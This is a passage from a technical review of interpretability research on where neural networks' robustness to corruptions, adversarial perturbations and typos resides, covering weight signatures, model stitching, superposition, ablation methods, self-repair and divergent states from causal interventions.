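| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | 23.6% | 44.7% | 43.6% | 51.6% |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 29.7% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 56.0% |

Changing only the first five layers closes 75 to 88% of the gap in corrupted accuracy. This is strong evidence that the early layers matter, because no other weights adapt afterwards. But the result covers only accuracy on corrupted images. The study reports clean accuracy with the signature removed, and that accuracy declines as α increases, so the table doesn't show how much of the robustness gain the five layers account for.

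Signatures from CIFAR-10 also raised a CIFAR-100 network's accuracy from 36.8% to 55.7%, nearly as much as signatures from CIFAR-100 did. This suggests that the early layers learn something about the corruption that depends little on the classes.

The main practical limit is that the user has to know which corruption is present. Without that information, a single VGG-16 trained on all 19 corruptions reached 84.3% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but lost 3 points of accuracy on clean images.

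Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WeightCode*, installed a correction that avoids this limit because it acts only on noisy inputs. They had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, write programs that edit a trained network's weights without gradient training. For a small vision transformer and Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, the program measured how noise shifts the tokens, found MLP neurons that were nearly idle on clean images, and rewrote two of them in each of three blocks. Each pair forms a gate:

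gate(z) = GELU(k(d·z − t)) − GELU(k(d·z − t) − K)

Here z is a token's state, d is the direction noise moves it, t is a threshold, and k and K set the gate's slope and maximum. GELU is a smooth function, close to 0 for large negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones. The gate therefore stays near 0 for clean tokens and levels off at K for noisy ones, subtracting the measured shift from them. The gate in block 2 opened on 99.5% of noisy image tokens and 0.5% of clean ones. The other two gates, in blocks 4 and 6, correct the token the network uses for classification.

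Li and colleagues then altered the gates. They define net gain as the change in accuracy on noisy images plus the change on clean images, both relative to the original network.

| Version | Net gain |
|---|---|
| All three gates | 31.75 points |
| Block-2 gate removed | 10.05 points |
| All gates removed | 0 |
| All gates held open | 19.43 points |
| Block-2 gate moved to two random neurons | 31.86 points |

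Removing only the block-2 gate eliminates about two-thirds of the net gain. It makes no difference which neurons hold this gate. Keeping the gates open lowers accuracy on clean images by 5 points, so their selectivity protects that accuracy.

The program chose where to put the correction, so the experiment doesn't show where ordinary robust training would have put one. But because the location is known, the experiment can be used to test causal mediation analysis. A method for locating robustness should find these gates, and one that looks only at clean images might miss them. Li and colleagues ran a contrast program, written for the original network, on the network with the gates. It treated the two block-2 neurons as free to overwrite because they were idle on clean images. Overwriting them did most of the damage in a rerun that broke the classification of 1,224 of 4,000 noisy test images.

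Li and colleagues also tested the noise correction on 25 corrupted versions of the test set. It raised accuracy for every kind of noise and for frost, and changed it by at most 0.27 points for the other corruptions. A program for low contrast had wider side effects. It strengthened the first layer's filters by a factor of 1.45 and added a gated correction in block 2. Individually, these two changes raised accuracy on low-contrast images by 10.95 and 9.63 points. Together they raised it by 17.93 points, so their effects overlap a little. The stronger filters also improved accuracy on blurred and foggy images but reduced it on noisy ones.

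Copying these numerical edits to independently trained transformers gave no benefit. Rerunning the programs, which measure each new network and recalculate the edit, preserved 83 to 110% of the original gain on average. Between ResNet-18s that shared pretrained weights, copied edits achieved 96% and 87% of the gain from rerunning. *Robust Weight Signatures* had likewise found that copying worked between networks that started from the same pretrained weights, but not between those that started from the same random weights.

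### Stitching two half-networks together

To compare two trained networks by stitching, researchers freeze the first half of one and the second half of the other, then train only a layer that connects the two halves, usually a linear map plus a constant. If the combined network performs about as well as the second network, they call the two networks functionally similar at that depth.

According to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Balogh and Jelasity stitched robust networks to non-robust ones in 2023 and found them functionally similar. Taken at face value, this would mean the two kinds of network represent images in much the same way, apart from a simple change of coordinates.

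But the connecting layer can classify the image itself. If a linear classifier could identify an image's class from the first half's output, a connecting layer trained on the correct labels can extract the class and produce activations that make the second half choose it. The hybrid then scores well even if the second half couldn't otherwise use the first half's features.

The same researchers, Balogh and Jelasity, later demonstrated this problem in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024). They stitched networks to themselves, a test in which every layer should be most similar to itself. When the connecting layers were trained on the right answers, this held for only 64% of layers in ResNet-18 and 24% in a vision transformer. It held for all layers when the connecting layers were fitted to reproduce the activations that the second half normally receives. They attribute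 the failures to activations unlike any of these.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* demonstrates this more directly by training the connecting layer on images containing a pixel pattern that revealed the class. Neither network had been trained on such patterns, but the hybrid used them, so the connecting layer must have learned to use them.

The study's alternative takes into account what each network ignores:

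1. Start from random noise and adjust it until the first half represents it almost exactly as it represents a real image.
2. Train the connecting layer on these artificial images, with the second network's own response to them as the target.
3. Test the hybrid on real images.

The connecting layer learns a useful mapping if the second network responds to the artificial images as it does to the real ones. If the second network responds to differences that the first half ignores, the layer learns the wrong targets and the hybrid does badly on real images.

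This test revealed differences between robust and non-robust networks that ordinary stitching had hidden, but robustness may not explain all of them. The representations of two robust networks corresponded better than those of any other pairing, including two non-robust networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Some of the mismatch between a robust and a non-robust network may therefore also occur between any two non-robust networks. The test also doesn't identify which layers are responsible for a robustness gain, since it measures how well two networks' representations correspond.

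### Mechanisms that belong to no single component

Some proposed causes of robustness are properties of a whole network, such as how its attention is distributed or how densely it packs its features. Researchers can't test these by transplanting one head or layer, but they can change the property during training and see whether the trained network is more robust.

Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, studied vision transformers that learn to copy a pretrained teacher's attention patterns but develop their own features. These students had been less robust than models fine-tuned from all of the teacher's weights. One possible cause was redundancy, the extent to which different tokens attend to the same places. Before running the experiment, Ponnock registered the prediction that making the students' attention less redundant would narrow the robustness gap.

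Ponnock added a penalty on redundancy at four strengths, with three random seeds for each. The robustness score was accuracy on four shifted test sets, such as sketches and unusually hard photographs, divided by accuracy on ordinary images. Because accuracy differed between runs, Ponnock compared models at equal accuracy, first matching each pair at its own level and then using a common level for all.

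| Penalty strength | Change in redundancy | Change in robustness, own level | Change in robustness, common level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.0025 | −0.29 points | −0.57 points |
| 0.3 | −0.0038 | +0.75 points | +0.82 points |
| 1.0 | −0.0100 | +0.23 points | −0.37 points |
| 3.0 | −0.0247 | −0.03 points | −0.55 points |

Redundancy fell steadily as the penalty increased, but robustness showed no trend. By the criteria fixed in advance, the result was "flat".

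The 95% intervals for the average changes extend 2.6 to 7.7 points either way, so the experiment could have missed an effect of a few points. The penalty also made the students' attention less like that of the more robust models. Redundancy was about 0.513 in those models and 0.468 in the students, and the penalty lowered the students' redundancy further. The experiment therefore didn't test whether students would benefit from attention more like that of the fine-tuned models.

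The robustness gap also came mostly from how long the students had trained. Under the original stopping rule, the students' robustness scores were 5.8, 3.2 and 1.8 points below those of the fine-tuned models. When the students completed their training schedules, the gaps shrank to 0.4, 0.1 and 1.1 points, although their attention structure barely changed. Training length may not explain most of the gap on corrupted images, since the one fine-tuned model tested on ImageNet-C was still about 4.5 points ahead of the fully trained students.

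Two other studies concern superposition, the overlapping representation of many features in too few neurons that the first section described. The overlap between the features' directions causes interference:

reading of feature j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(fᵢ · fⱼ), summed over the other features i

Here aᵢ is how active feature i is, and fᵢ is its direction, scaled to length 1. Suppose 100 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.05, and a perturbation changes the activity of each by 0.1. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the reading typically shifts by about 0.05. If an attacker chooses the signs so that the contributions add up, the reading shifts by 0.5.

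In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and reconstruct them. They controlled superposition through sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent from an input. Sparse features rarely interfere in ordinary data, so the network can pack more of them into the same neurons. Across 30 models, greater sparsity produced more superposition and greater vulnerability to attack, except for a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

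Sparsity changes the inputs as well as the network, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that having fewer active features should make attacks harder, in which case the experiment understates that effect. They also tested the reverse and found that adversarial training reduced superposition at a given sparsity. But the adversarially trained models were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the amount of superposition can't be the whole mechanism. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the features matters too.

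Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first released in 2025, controlled superposition mainly by narrowing a layer so that it has fewer dimensions than there are classes. For a linear network, they derive the most efficient perturbation δ for changing the answer from class j to class k:

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. Attacks found by ordinary gradient search closely matched the formula's prediction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. However, the formula is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, and it holds for any linear network, with or without superposition. The match therefore confirms that attacks follow the geometry of the features, but does not show that superposition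 causes the vulnerability. More informatively, the share of attacks that worked on a second model rose from 5% to 98% as the two models' feature arrangements converged. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

Evidence from full-sized networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in ResNet-18, so they compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training. The more robust versions appeared to have less superposition, based on an indirect measure. This is evidence that adversarial training reduces superposition in real networks, but the reduction may not be what makes them robust.

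### What a training intervention can show

A training intervention measures the total effect of a change in training, and only part of that effect may pass through the property of interest. Attributing the total effect to the property assumes that the change influences robustness in no other way. This is less of a problem for activation patching, because the weights stay fixed and only the computation downstream of the patch changes in response. During training, all the other weights can change too. The network may compensate for a mechanism that the experimenter has suppressed, giving a null result even if that mechanism normally matters. It may also become more robust through a side effect of the training penalty.

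Checking for side effects makes the assumption more plausible. Ponnock found that the redundancy penalty hardly affected how concentrated each token's attention was, how closely students matched the teacher, or how accurate they were after full training. Changing the same property by a second method also helps, since sparsity and layer width probably have different side effects.

The closest equivalent to holding superposition fixed would be to train a network adversarially with a penalty that keeps superposition at its original level. If the network became as robust as one trained without the penalty, the gain in robustness would not require lower superposition. The toy networks would be the place to start, because researchers can measure their superposition exactly.

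### Do the findings agree?

For image classifiers, most evidence locates robustness in the early layers. On small images, adversarial retraining and weight signatures both support this, even though the retraining results concern attacks and the signatures concern natural corruptions. On ImageNet, freezing or reverting early layers still helps with corruptions, but Siddiqui and Breuel found that robustness to attacks also depends on the middle modules.

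Gao and colleagues appear to locate robustness in even later layers. They applied the final classifier to each layer of their blur-trained vision transformers and found that, in the middle-to-late layers, these models began to give the correct class a higher probability than the original did. They suggest that the mechanism may be in those layers. But this is only where the classifier can detect the improvement, and a change to the weights of any earlier layer could have caused it. Their models all started from the same weights, so a natural next test would be to transplant blocks between them in both directions.

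Early layers also have an advantage because a correction there protects every later layer, whereas a late layer has to undo whatever the earlier ones have done to the perturbed signal. Training may put robustness in the early layers because that is easiest, rather than because later layers can't provide it. The ImageNet results fit this view if recognising large objects under attack requires information from a wider area than the first layers' receptive fields cover.

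All of these robustness experiments use images or toy data. Their results may not carry over to typos, because a language model can often identify a misspelled word only by combining several tokens. Restoring clean activations worked best in the early layers of Phi-3.5 and Llama 3, but that shows which layers carry the damage in a fragile model. Locating the source of resistance to typos would require swapping weights between a resistant language model and a less resistant one with the same starting point.

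## How ablation differs from patching and transplantation

Restoration, transplantation and ablation test different claims:

- Restoration tests whether a component's clean activation is enough to undo the damage from a perturbation.
- Transplantation tests whether a component's learned weights are enough to make a fragile model more robust.
- Ablation tests whether the network can do without the component.

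A component can pass one of these tests and fail the others, so an ablation can't stand in for a restoration or a transplant.

### Types of ablation

Ablation replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value, and the choice of value determines what the experimenter compares the working component with.

| Ablation | Replacement | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | A component that adds nothing |
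| Mean | The component's average activation over a reference set | A component that gives the same typical output for every input |
| Resample | Its activation on another input, chosen at random | A component that responds to the wrong input |
| Counterfactual | Its activation on a matched input without the relevant information | A component that lacks only that information |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least harm | The best component that ignores the input |
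| Weight deletion | Output weights with some or all directions removed | A component that can't write in those directions |

Injection is a counterfactual ablation in which the matched input is the perturbed one.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement does harm. It deletes information about the input, which is the loss that the experimenter wants to measure. It can also "spoof" later components, either by making the input look like a different one or by creating a combination of activations that the network never met in training. Optimal ablation keeps spoofing to a minimum by replacing the activation with

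a* = the constant a that minimises the average loss when M is set to a

No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. A random replacement amounts to a mixture of constants, each of which does at least as much damage as the best one. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

Suppose a component outputs +2 on half of the inputs and −2 on the other half, and the rest of the network uses only the square of this output, which is always 4. The component's mean output is 0, so zero ablation and mean ablation both change the square to 0 on every input, and the component looks essential. But fixing the component's output at 2 leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. The rest of the network needs a value of that size but no information from the component.

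Li and Janson compared ablation methods in GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. For the median head or MLP, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, so most of the damage from zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value. Optimal ablation did 18% as much damage as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation.

An experimenter studying robustness would have to use the same constant for clean and perturbed inputs, because two constants would carry information about whether the input was perturbed. Li and Janson's loss measures how far the model's output departs from the original after ablation. The original output may be wrong on a perturbed input, so it makes more sense to measure the loss against the right answer.

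Weight deletion looks like a different kind of intervention, but for a single component it is equivalent to changing the activation. An attention head multiplies its activation a(x) by its output weights W and adds the result to the residual stream. To delete a direction u of length 1, the experimenter replaces W with W(I − uuᵀ), and the head's output becomes

W a(x) − (Wu)(u · a(x))

The weight edit removes exactly one term, and *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that removing the same direction from the activation removes the same term. In five small trained transformers, the two methods gave scores that differed by less than 0.00001 logits. Deleting all of a component's output weights is therefore the same as zeroing its output on every input, apart from any bias term.

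### The patching-ablation theorem

Khemais also proves that patching and ablation measure different quantities, even in a very simple network. Suppose that the network's decision depends on a score

s(x) = b + c₁(x) + c₂(x) + … + cₙ(x)

where b is a constant and cᵢ(x) is what component i contributes on input x. Khemais calls these components carriers. The two interventions then change the recipient's score as follows:

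change from patching carrier i = cᵢ(donor) − cᵢ(recipient)

change from ablating carrier i = −cᵢ(recipient)

Neither the patching effect nor the ablation effect limits the size of the other. A carrier that contributes 3 in both runs has a patching effect of 0 and an ablation effect of −3. A carrier that contributes 3 in the donor and 0 in the recipient has a patching effect of 3 and an ablation effect of 0.

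Suppose b is 1.5, each of three carriers contributes +1 when clean and −1 when perturbed, and a positive score gives the right answer.

| Run or intervention | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 4.5 | Right |
| Perturbed run | −1.5 | Wrong |
| Restore one carrier in the perturbed run | 0.5 | Right |
| Inject one perturbed carrier into the clean run | 2.5 | Right |
| Delete one carrier from the clean run | 3.5 | Right |
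| Delete one carrier from the perturbed run | −0.5 | Wrong |
| Delete all three carriers from either run | 1.5 | Right |

Restoring any one carrier corrects the answer. Deleting any one carrier from the clean run leaves the answer correct, so no carrier looks necessary. The theorem concerns ablation in the recipient, which is the perturbed run here. Deleting one carrier from the perturbed run removes a harmful contribution of −1, which helps but doesn't correct the answer.

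Deleting all three makes the clean and perturbed scores equal, because nothing that responds to the perturbation remains. The network's outputs for both inputs are then correct, but only because b is positive. If b were −0.5, both would be wrong.

The theorem's formulas also show how to get the same information from ablation as from restoration. If the experimenter ablates carrier i in both runs, the clean score falls by cᵢ(clean) and the perturbed score falls by cᵢ(perturbed). The gap between the two scores shrinks by

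cᵢ(clean) − cᵢ(perturbed)

which is exactly what restoring the carrier wins back. In the example, deleting one carrier from both runs reduces the gap from 6 to 4, and restoring one raises the perturbed score by the same 2 points. Ablating a component that carries damage therefore narrows the gap, while ablating one that counteracts the perturbation widens it. The equality holds only when contributions simply add up, but the two signs are a useful guide to what an ablation on clean and perturbed inputs should look for.

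Khemais found a similar mismatch in a small transformer trained to look up values by their keys. In some questions the key was in code, so the network had to decode it first. Patching the first MLP's output from an uncoded question into a coded one recovered a median of 104% of the difference in score and switched the answer in 85% of cases. Yet with the weights at the same site ablated, the network still answered 57% of coded questions correctly. Nearly all its other answers were those it would have given if it had taken the code literally, so it had lost some of its ability to decode but could still look up values. The study's ablations delete only the directions along which donor and recipient differ most, so part of the MLP's role may have survived.

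A larger ablation can also have the opposite effect from a smaller one. Deleting one attention head from another of these networks made it wrongly decode 93% of the uncoded keys, while it still handled 96% of the coded ones correctly. Also deleting the MLP in the same block reversed the error, so that the network took 98% of the coded keys literally and handled almost all of the uncoded ones correctly.

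### Typo neurons and typo heads

An ablation that lowers accuracy on perturbed inputs shows that the network uses the component, but the component may be just as important on clean inputs. The relevant quantity is the change in the corruption drop:

change in drop = accuracy lost on perturbed inputs − accuracy lost on clean inputs

Tsuji and colleagues define typo neurons as the 0.5% of neurons whose activation rises most on misspelled text, compared with both the clean text and the correctly spelled text with extra token splits. Typo heads are the 1.5% of attention heads whose spread of attention changes most. Most of these attend more widely when the text contains a typo. They chose both groups on 100 examples and zeroed them on the rest, which all had one misspelled word. The table gives accuracy on clean and misspelled inputs, and the changes in the accuracy drop follow from these figures.

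| Model | Intact | Without typo neurons | Change in drop | Without typo heads | Change in drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% / 86% | 84% / 73% | −3 | 81% / 75% | −8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% / 93% | 93% / 90% | −4 | 89% / 81% | +1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% / 95% | 96% / 91% | 0 | 69% / 67% | −3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% / 69% | 73% / 46% | −4 | 0% / 0% | −31 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% / 90% | 87% / 79% | −2 | 18% / 17% | −9 |
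| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% / 94% | 83% / 80% | −3 | 10% / 9% | −5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 100% / 92% | 84% / 71% | +5 | 46% / 41% | −3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% / 92% | 86% / 80% | −2 | 39% / 37% | −6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% / 95% | 92% / 82% | +5 | 13% / 12% | −4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 100% / 96% | 93% / 85% | +4 | 15% / 15% | −4 |

The heads show no sign of a specific role in resisting typos. Gemma 2 9B is the only model in which removing them widened the accuracy drop caused by typos. It lost 11 points on clean inputs and 12 on misspelled ones, a difference that could come from rounding. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the heads eliminated the whole 31-point drop, but only because the model no longer answered anything correctly. In half of the models, removing the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered clean accuracy even more.

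The neurons look more promising in three of the four Qwen models, where removing them widened the drop by 4 or 5 points. Removing the same number of random neurons changed the drop by at most 1 point. But even in these three models, most of the harm also occurred on clean inputs. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen, for example, lost 21 points on misspelled inputs and 16 on clean ones.

General harm might even explain the extra 5 points. Suppose the right answer leads its rivals by much less when a word is misspelled. Lowering its score by the same amount on clean and misspelled inputs would then cause more errors on the misspelled ones. Removing random neurons doesn't rule this out, because it lowered these models' clean accuracy by only about 1 point. A better control would remove other neurons that reduce clean accuracy as much as the typo neurons do.

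Tsuji and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish components that correct typos from those that typos disrupt. For example, one of their typo heads in Gemma 2 9B ordinarily recognises sentence boundaries. Restoring a head's activation from the clean input could help separate the two cases, since it should improve the model's output if typos disrupt the head but worsen it if the head corrects them.

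### Controls of the same size

Even when an ablation effect looks specific, it may come from the size of the change. Mean ablation shifts the residual stream by some distance, and some parts of a network may be fragile to any shift of that size. Kousar and Zia (2026) tested this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, using an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process image patches in order and keep a running summary.

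Ablating a block adds a vector to the stream, equal to the block's average output minus its actual output. The control adds the same numbers in a shuffled order. It has the same length and enters at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed. Kousar and Zia then calculate

content effect = accuracy with the shuffled vector − accuracy with the real ablation

A positive value means that losing the block's content does more harm than a random change of the same size.

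In the smallest MambaVision model, ablating one attention block lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.13 points, more than ablating any other block. The shuffled-vector control for that block lowered accuracy even more, by about 1.3 points, though in an ordinary analysis the block would count as the most important. Averaged over all 12 blocks, the content effect was −0.016 points, and ablation did significantly more harm than the control in only one block.

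The test can detect content effects. In DeiT-Small, a standard vision transformer, some real ablations caused losses up to 4.2 points larger than their controls did. MambaVision's blocks also had less room for such effects, since ablating one caused an average loss of only 0.34 points, compared with 2.10 in DeiT-Small. Relative to the loss from ablation, MambaVision's content effects were far smaller than DeiT-Small's but about as large as those in Swin-T, another transformer.

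Ablating all six attention blocks together caused a 20.6-point drop, seven times the sum of the drops from ablating each one separately. Putting shuffled vectors in the same six places caused a 7.8-point drop, even when Kousar and Zia kept the vectors aligned with one another while shuffling. The blocks' content clearly matters, but when only one block is removed, the others largely make up for its loss.

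Kousar and Zia repeated the single-block test on images with four kinds of corruption. Under Gaussian noise, ablating any one of three early Mamba blocks lowered performance more than its control did, by up to 4.1 points. None of these blocks had a significant content effect on clean images, so they are good candidates for components that help the network resist noise. The pattern didn't extend to the other corruptions. No block's ablation differed significantly from its control under reduced contrast. Under JPEG compression and defocus blur, most of the ablations that differed significantly did less harm than their controls.

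One weakness is that the replacement values were averages over clean images, so each ablation also removed the typical effect of noise on the block. In a separate test with larger images, the average content effect was 0.23 points with averages from the larger images and about zero with averages from images of the original size. An experimenter who ablates on noisy images should therefore also try averages from noisy images.

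### Removing too little or too much

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read some property, such as whether an image is noisy, from a network's activations. *Refit the Probe* shows that deleting the direction a probe uses leaves the information in the activations. Good performance after the deletion therefore doesn't show that the network can do without the information, though researchers often conclude that it does.

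The study trained small networks on tasks such as parity, which requires tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In one network, a probe read the parity with 98.7% accuracy. After the probe's direction was deleted, a new probe reached 98.8%. A network that stores the same value y twice, as (y, y), would behave like this. Deleting the first copy disables a probe that reads it, but a new probe can read the second.

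A more thorough method finds a probe's direction, deletes it, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats. The study stopped when no linear probe beat chance or when it had deleted 100 of the 128 dimensions. On parity and a second task about reordering objects, deleting one direction had lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set eliminated 78 to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of network and task. Deleting the same number of random directions eliminated at most 4%.

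In many runs, even the thorough version of ablation reached its 100-dimension cap while a probe could still read some of the information. It also removes only what a linear probe can read. In one parity network, 23 deletions reduced new probes to chance, yet the network still solved the task.

Restoring the second-to-last block of a pretrained language model recovered about 98% of the lost score in the study's earlier experiment, while deleting a single direction there barely lowered the score. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the restoration replaced all 768 dimensions of the stream and the deletion removed only one. The interventions differ in size as well as in kind, so the contrast isn't evidence that the network can do without the information at that block.

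Whole heads and MLPs pose the opposite problem, because many tasks share them. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, built circuits for six tasks in five language models, including addition, logic and science questions. They used attribution methods to find the top 10% of components on each example, then kept those that recurred in at least half of the examples. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more harm than ablating a random set of the same size and composition, which is the usual test of necessity.

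Each circuit was tested for specificity to its task by comparing the harm to that task from ablating the circuit with the average harm from ablating the other five.

| Circuits made of | Extra loss from own circuit, zero ablation | Extra loss from own circuit, mean ablation | Share of each example's circuit that recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 0.7 points | 1.6 points | 88.6% |
| Neurons | 29.4 points | 36.1 points | 3.9% |

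The circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent across examples but hardly specific to a task. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLPs. The neuron circuits were much more specific, but few of their neurons recurred from one example to the next. This contrast held under both types of ablation and with a second attribution method, which gave extra losses of 5.4 and 26.8 points under zero ablation.

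An experiment on robustness could have the same problem. If ablating an MLP ruins a model's performance on misspelled questions, the model may need that MLP for every question, misspelled or not. Testing the same ablation on clean inputs from the same task, and on an unrelated task, would show whether it does.

### Self-repair

Ablation can also understate a component's importance because later components compensate for its removal, which is called self-repair or the Hydra effect. Self-repair differs from the redundancy in the three-carrier example, where the answer stayed the same even though the other two carriers remained at +1. If deleting one carrier made another rise from 1 to 1.8, ablation would measure a drop of 0.2 (from 4.5 to 4.3) instead of 1 (from 4.5 to 3.5).

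*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) measured self-repair among the name mover heads of GPT-2 small. The intact model scored the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Ablating the three main name movers changed this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

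A backup that does nothing until the main heads fail looks the same as an irrelevant head in any test that changes one component of the intact model at a time. To find such backups, Gong and colleagues ablate each head twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them, and rank the heads by

growth = effect of ablation without the main heads − effect of ablation with them

This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues first removed a different set of three heads, matched for damage and depth, the ranking's success rate fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the network is damaged.

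They then confirmed that the heads near the top of the ranking do the repair. They removed the main heads and held these heads at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell sharply, so the change in these heads' outputs had been supporting the answer.

The original study of this task identified the backup heads by disabling the main heads, so a method that does the same has an advantage. The method also worked in eight other language models, where the heads it added to an incomplete circuit improved the circuit more than random heads did. However, the amount of self-repair may depend on how the experimenter disables the main heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues saw little self-repair in most of the similar backup heads when they injected perturbed activations instead.

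Self-repair complicates robustness experiments because perturbing the input can itself disable a component, and a backup that is inactive in the clean run may then become active. Ablating the backup on clean inputs would miss its role, but ablating it on perturbed inputs could show that the network's robustness depends on it.

### Reading the three tests together

The table below assumes a fragile model and a robust one with the same architecture. A "yes" has the following meaning for each test:

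- **Restoration:** the component's clean activation recovers a substantial part of the fragile model's corruption drop.
- **Ablation:** removing the component from the robust model costs more accuracy on perturbed inputs than on clean ones, and the difference is larger than for a matched control.
- **Transplant:** the robust model's weights raise the fragile model's perturbed accuracy by more than weights from a second fragile model do.

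A "no" is usually weaker evidence than a "yes", because redundancy, self-repair or a missing partner can hide a component's role.

| Restoration | Ablation | Transplant | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The component carries damage in the fragile model, and its weights account for some of the robust model's advantage. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The component carries damage and the robust model depends on it, but its weights need changes elsewhere to work, or they don't suit the fragile model's other layers. |
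| Yes | No | Yes | The component's weights can confer robustness, but the robust model has another component that can do the same job. |
| Yes | No | No | The component carries damage that probably starts earlier, and the source of the robustness is likely to be elsewhere. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Robust training has probably given the component a new protective role, although it carried little damage before. |
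| No | Yes | No | The component helps to protect the robust model, but only together with other components that changed in training. |
| No | No | Yes | The weights can protect the fragile model, but the robust model doesn't depend on them, perhaps because it has a backup. |
| No | No | No | There is no evidence that the component matters by itself, but it may still matter as part of a group. |

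## When an intervention creates a state the network never reaches

Restoration, transplantation and ablation all put a network into an artificial state, which gives rise to a general objection:

1. An intervention combines a component's value from one condition with surroundings from another.
2. The network may never produce that combination by itself.
3. Its response to the combination may come from machinery that it doesn't use in normal operation.
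4. The measured effect may therefore not describe the normal mechanism.

An intervention always mixes two conditions, but the mixture matters only if later layers receive it. When an experimenter restores the whole residual stream, the later layers repeat the clean run.

Determining whether the network could produce the mixture by itself requires evidence. In the earlier toy examples with a component M and its bypass B, restoration creates M = 1 and B = 0, and injection creates M = 0 and B = 1. Neither of the two inputs produces these states, although a third input might. The total effect compares two ordinary runs, but the other four mediation effects each depend on at least one mixture.

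Evidence is also needed on whether the response comes from mechanisms the network does not normally use, and this is the hardest step to check. Even if it does, only some claims are undermined. The claim that restoring this layer raises accuracy in fog would still be true, but the claim that the network normally recognises birds through this layer might be false.

### Measuring the divergence

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric reason to expect unnatural states. Suppose two neurons' natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Combining the first neuron's value from the first input with the second neuron's value from the second input gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so outside the disc. The paper proves that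 the only convex shapes in which such combinations always stay natural are boxes aligned with the neurons' axes.

To measure the divergence in real models, they use the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that points must travel to turn one cloud of activations into another. The baseline is the distance between two sets of natural activations. They tested three methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

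- adding the average difference between two conditions to an activation
- replacing an activation with a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations as sums of a few features
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a change of coordinates until some directions stand for a chosen variable, and then patches only those directions

All three moved activations further than the baseline. Restoring a whole head or MLP is different because the patched activation comes from a real run. Any divergence arises when that activation combines with the rest of the residual stream, so it should be measured downstream of the patch.

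Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect the later computation. Suppose two neurons are always equal on natural inputs, and the next layer uses only their sum. Changing them from (3, 3) to (5, 1) creates a state that no natural input produces, but the sum is still 6. The divergence would matter only for a claim about what each neuron contributes.

Their example of a harmful ("pernicious") divergence is a small network that assigns an input to class A if three hidden units sum to more than zero. The intervention adds the average difference between the two classes to inputs from class B.

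| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first input, after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second input, after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention works on both inputs from class B, but it works on the first only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. An experimenter who looked only at the network's outputs would think both inputs had taken the normal route to class A.

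An unnatural state can also have an effect that appears only later. When Grant and colleagues extended this network with a third class and a context signal, the network still classified the first altered input as class A under a weak signal. A stronger signal switched that input to the third class but did not do the same to natural inputs. Testing an intervention in only one context can therefore miss a change the intervention has caused.

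### A loss that keeps interventions close to natural states

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a second term to the training of DAS, called the counterfactual latent loss. For each intervention, they average natural activations that already have the variable values the intervention should produce. If ĥ is the activation after the intervention and h* is that average, the loss is

½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

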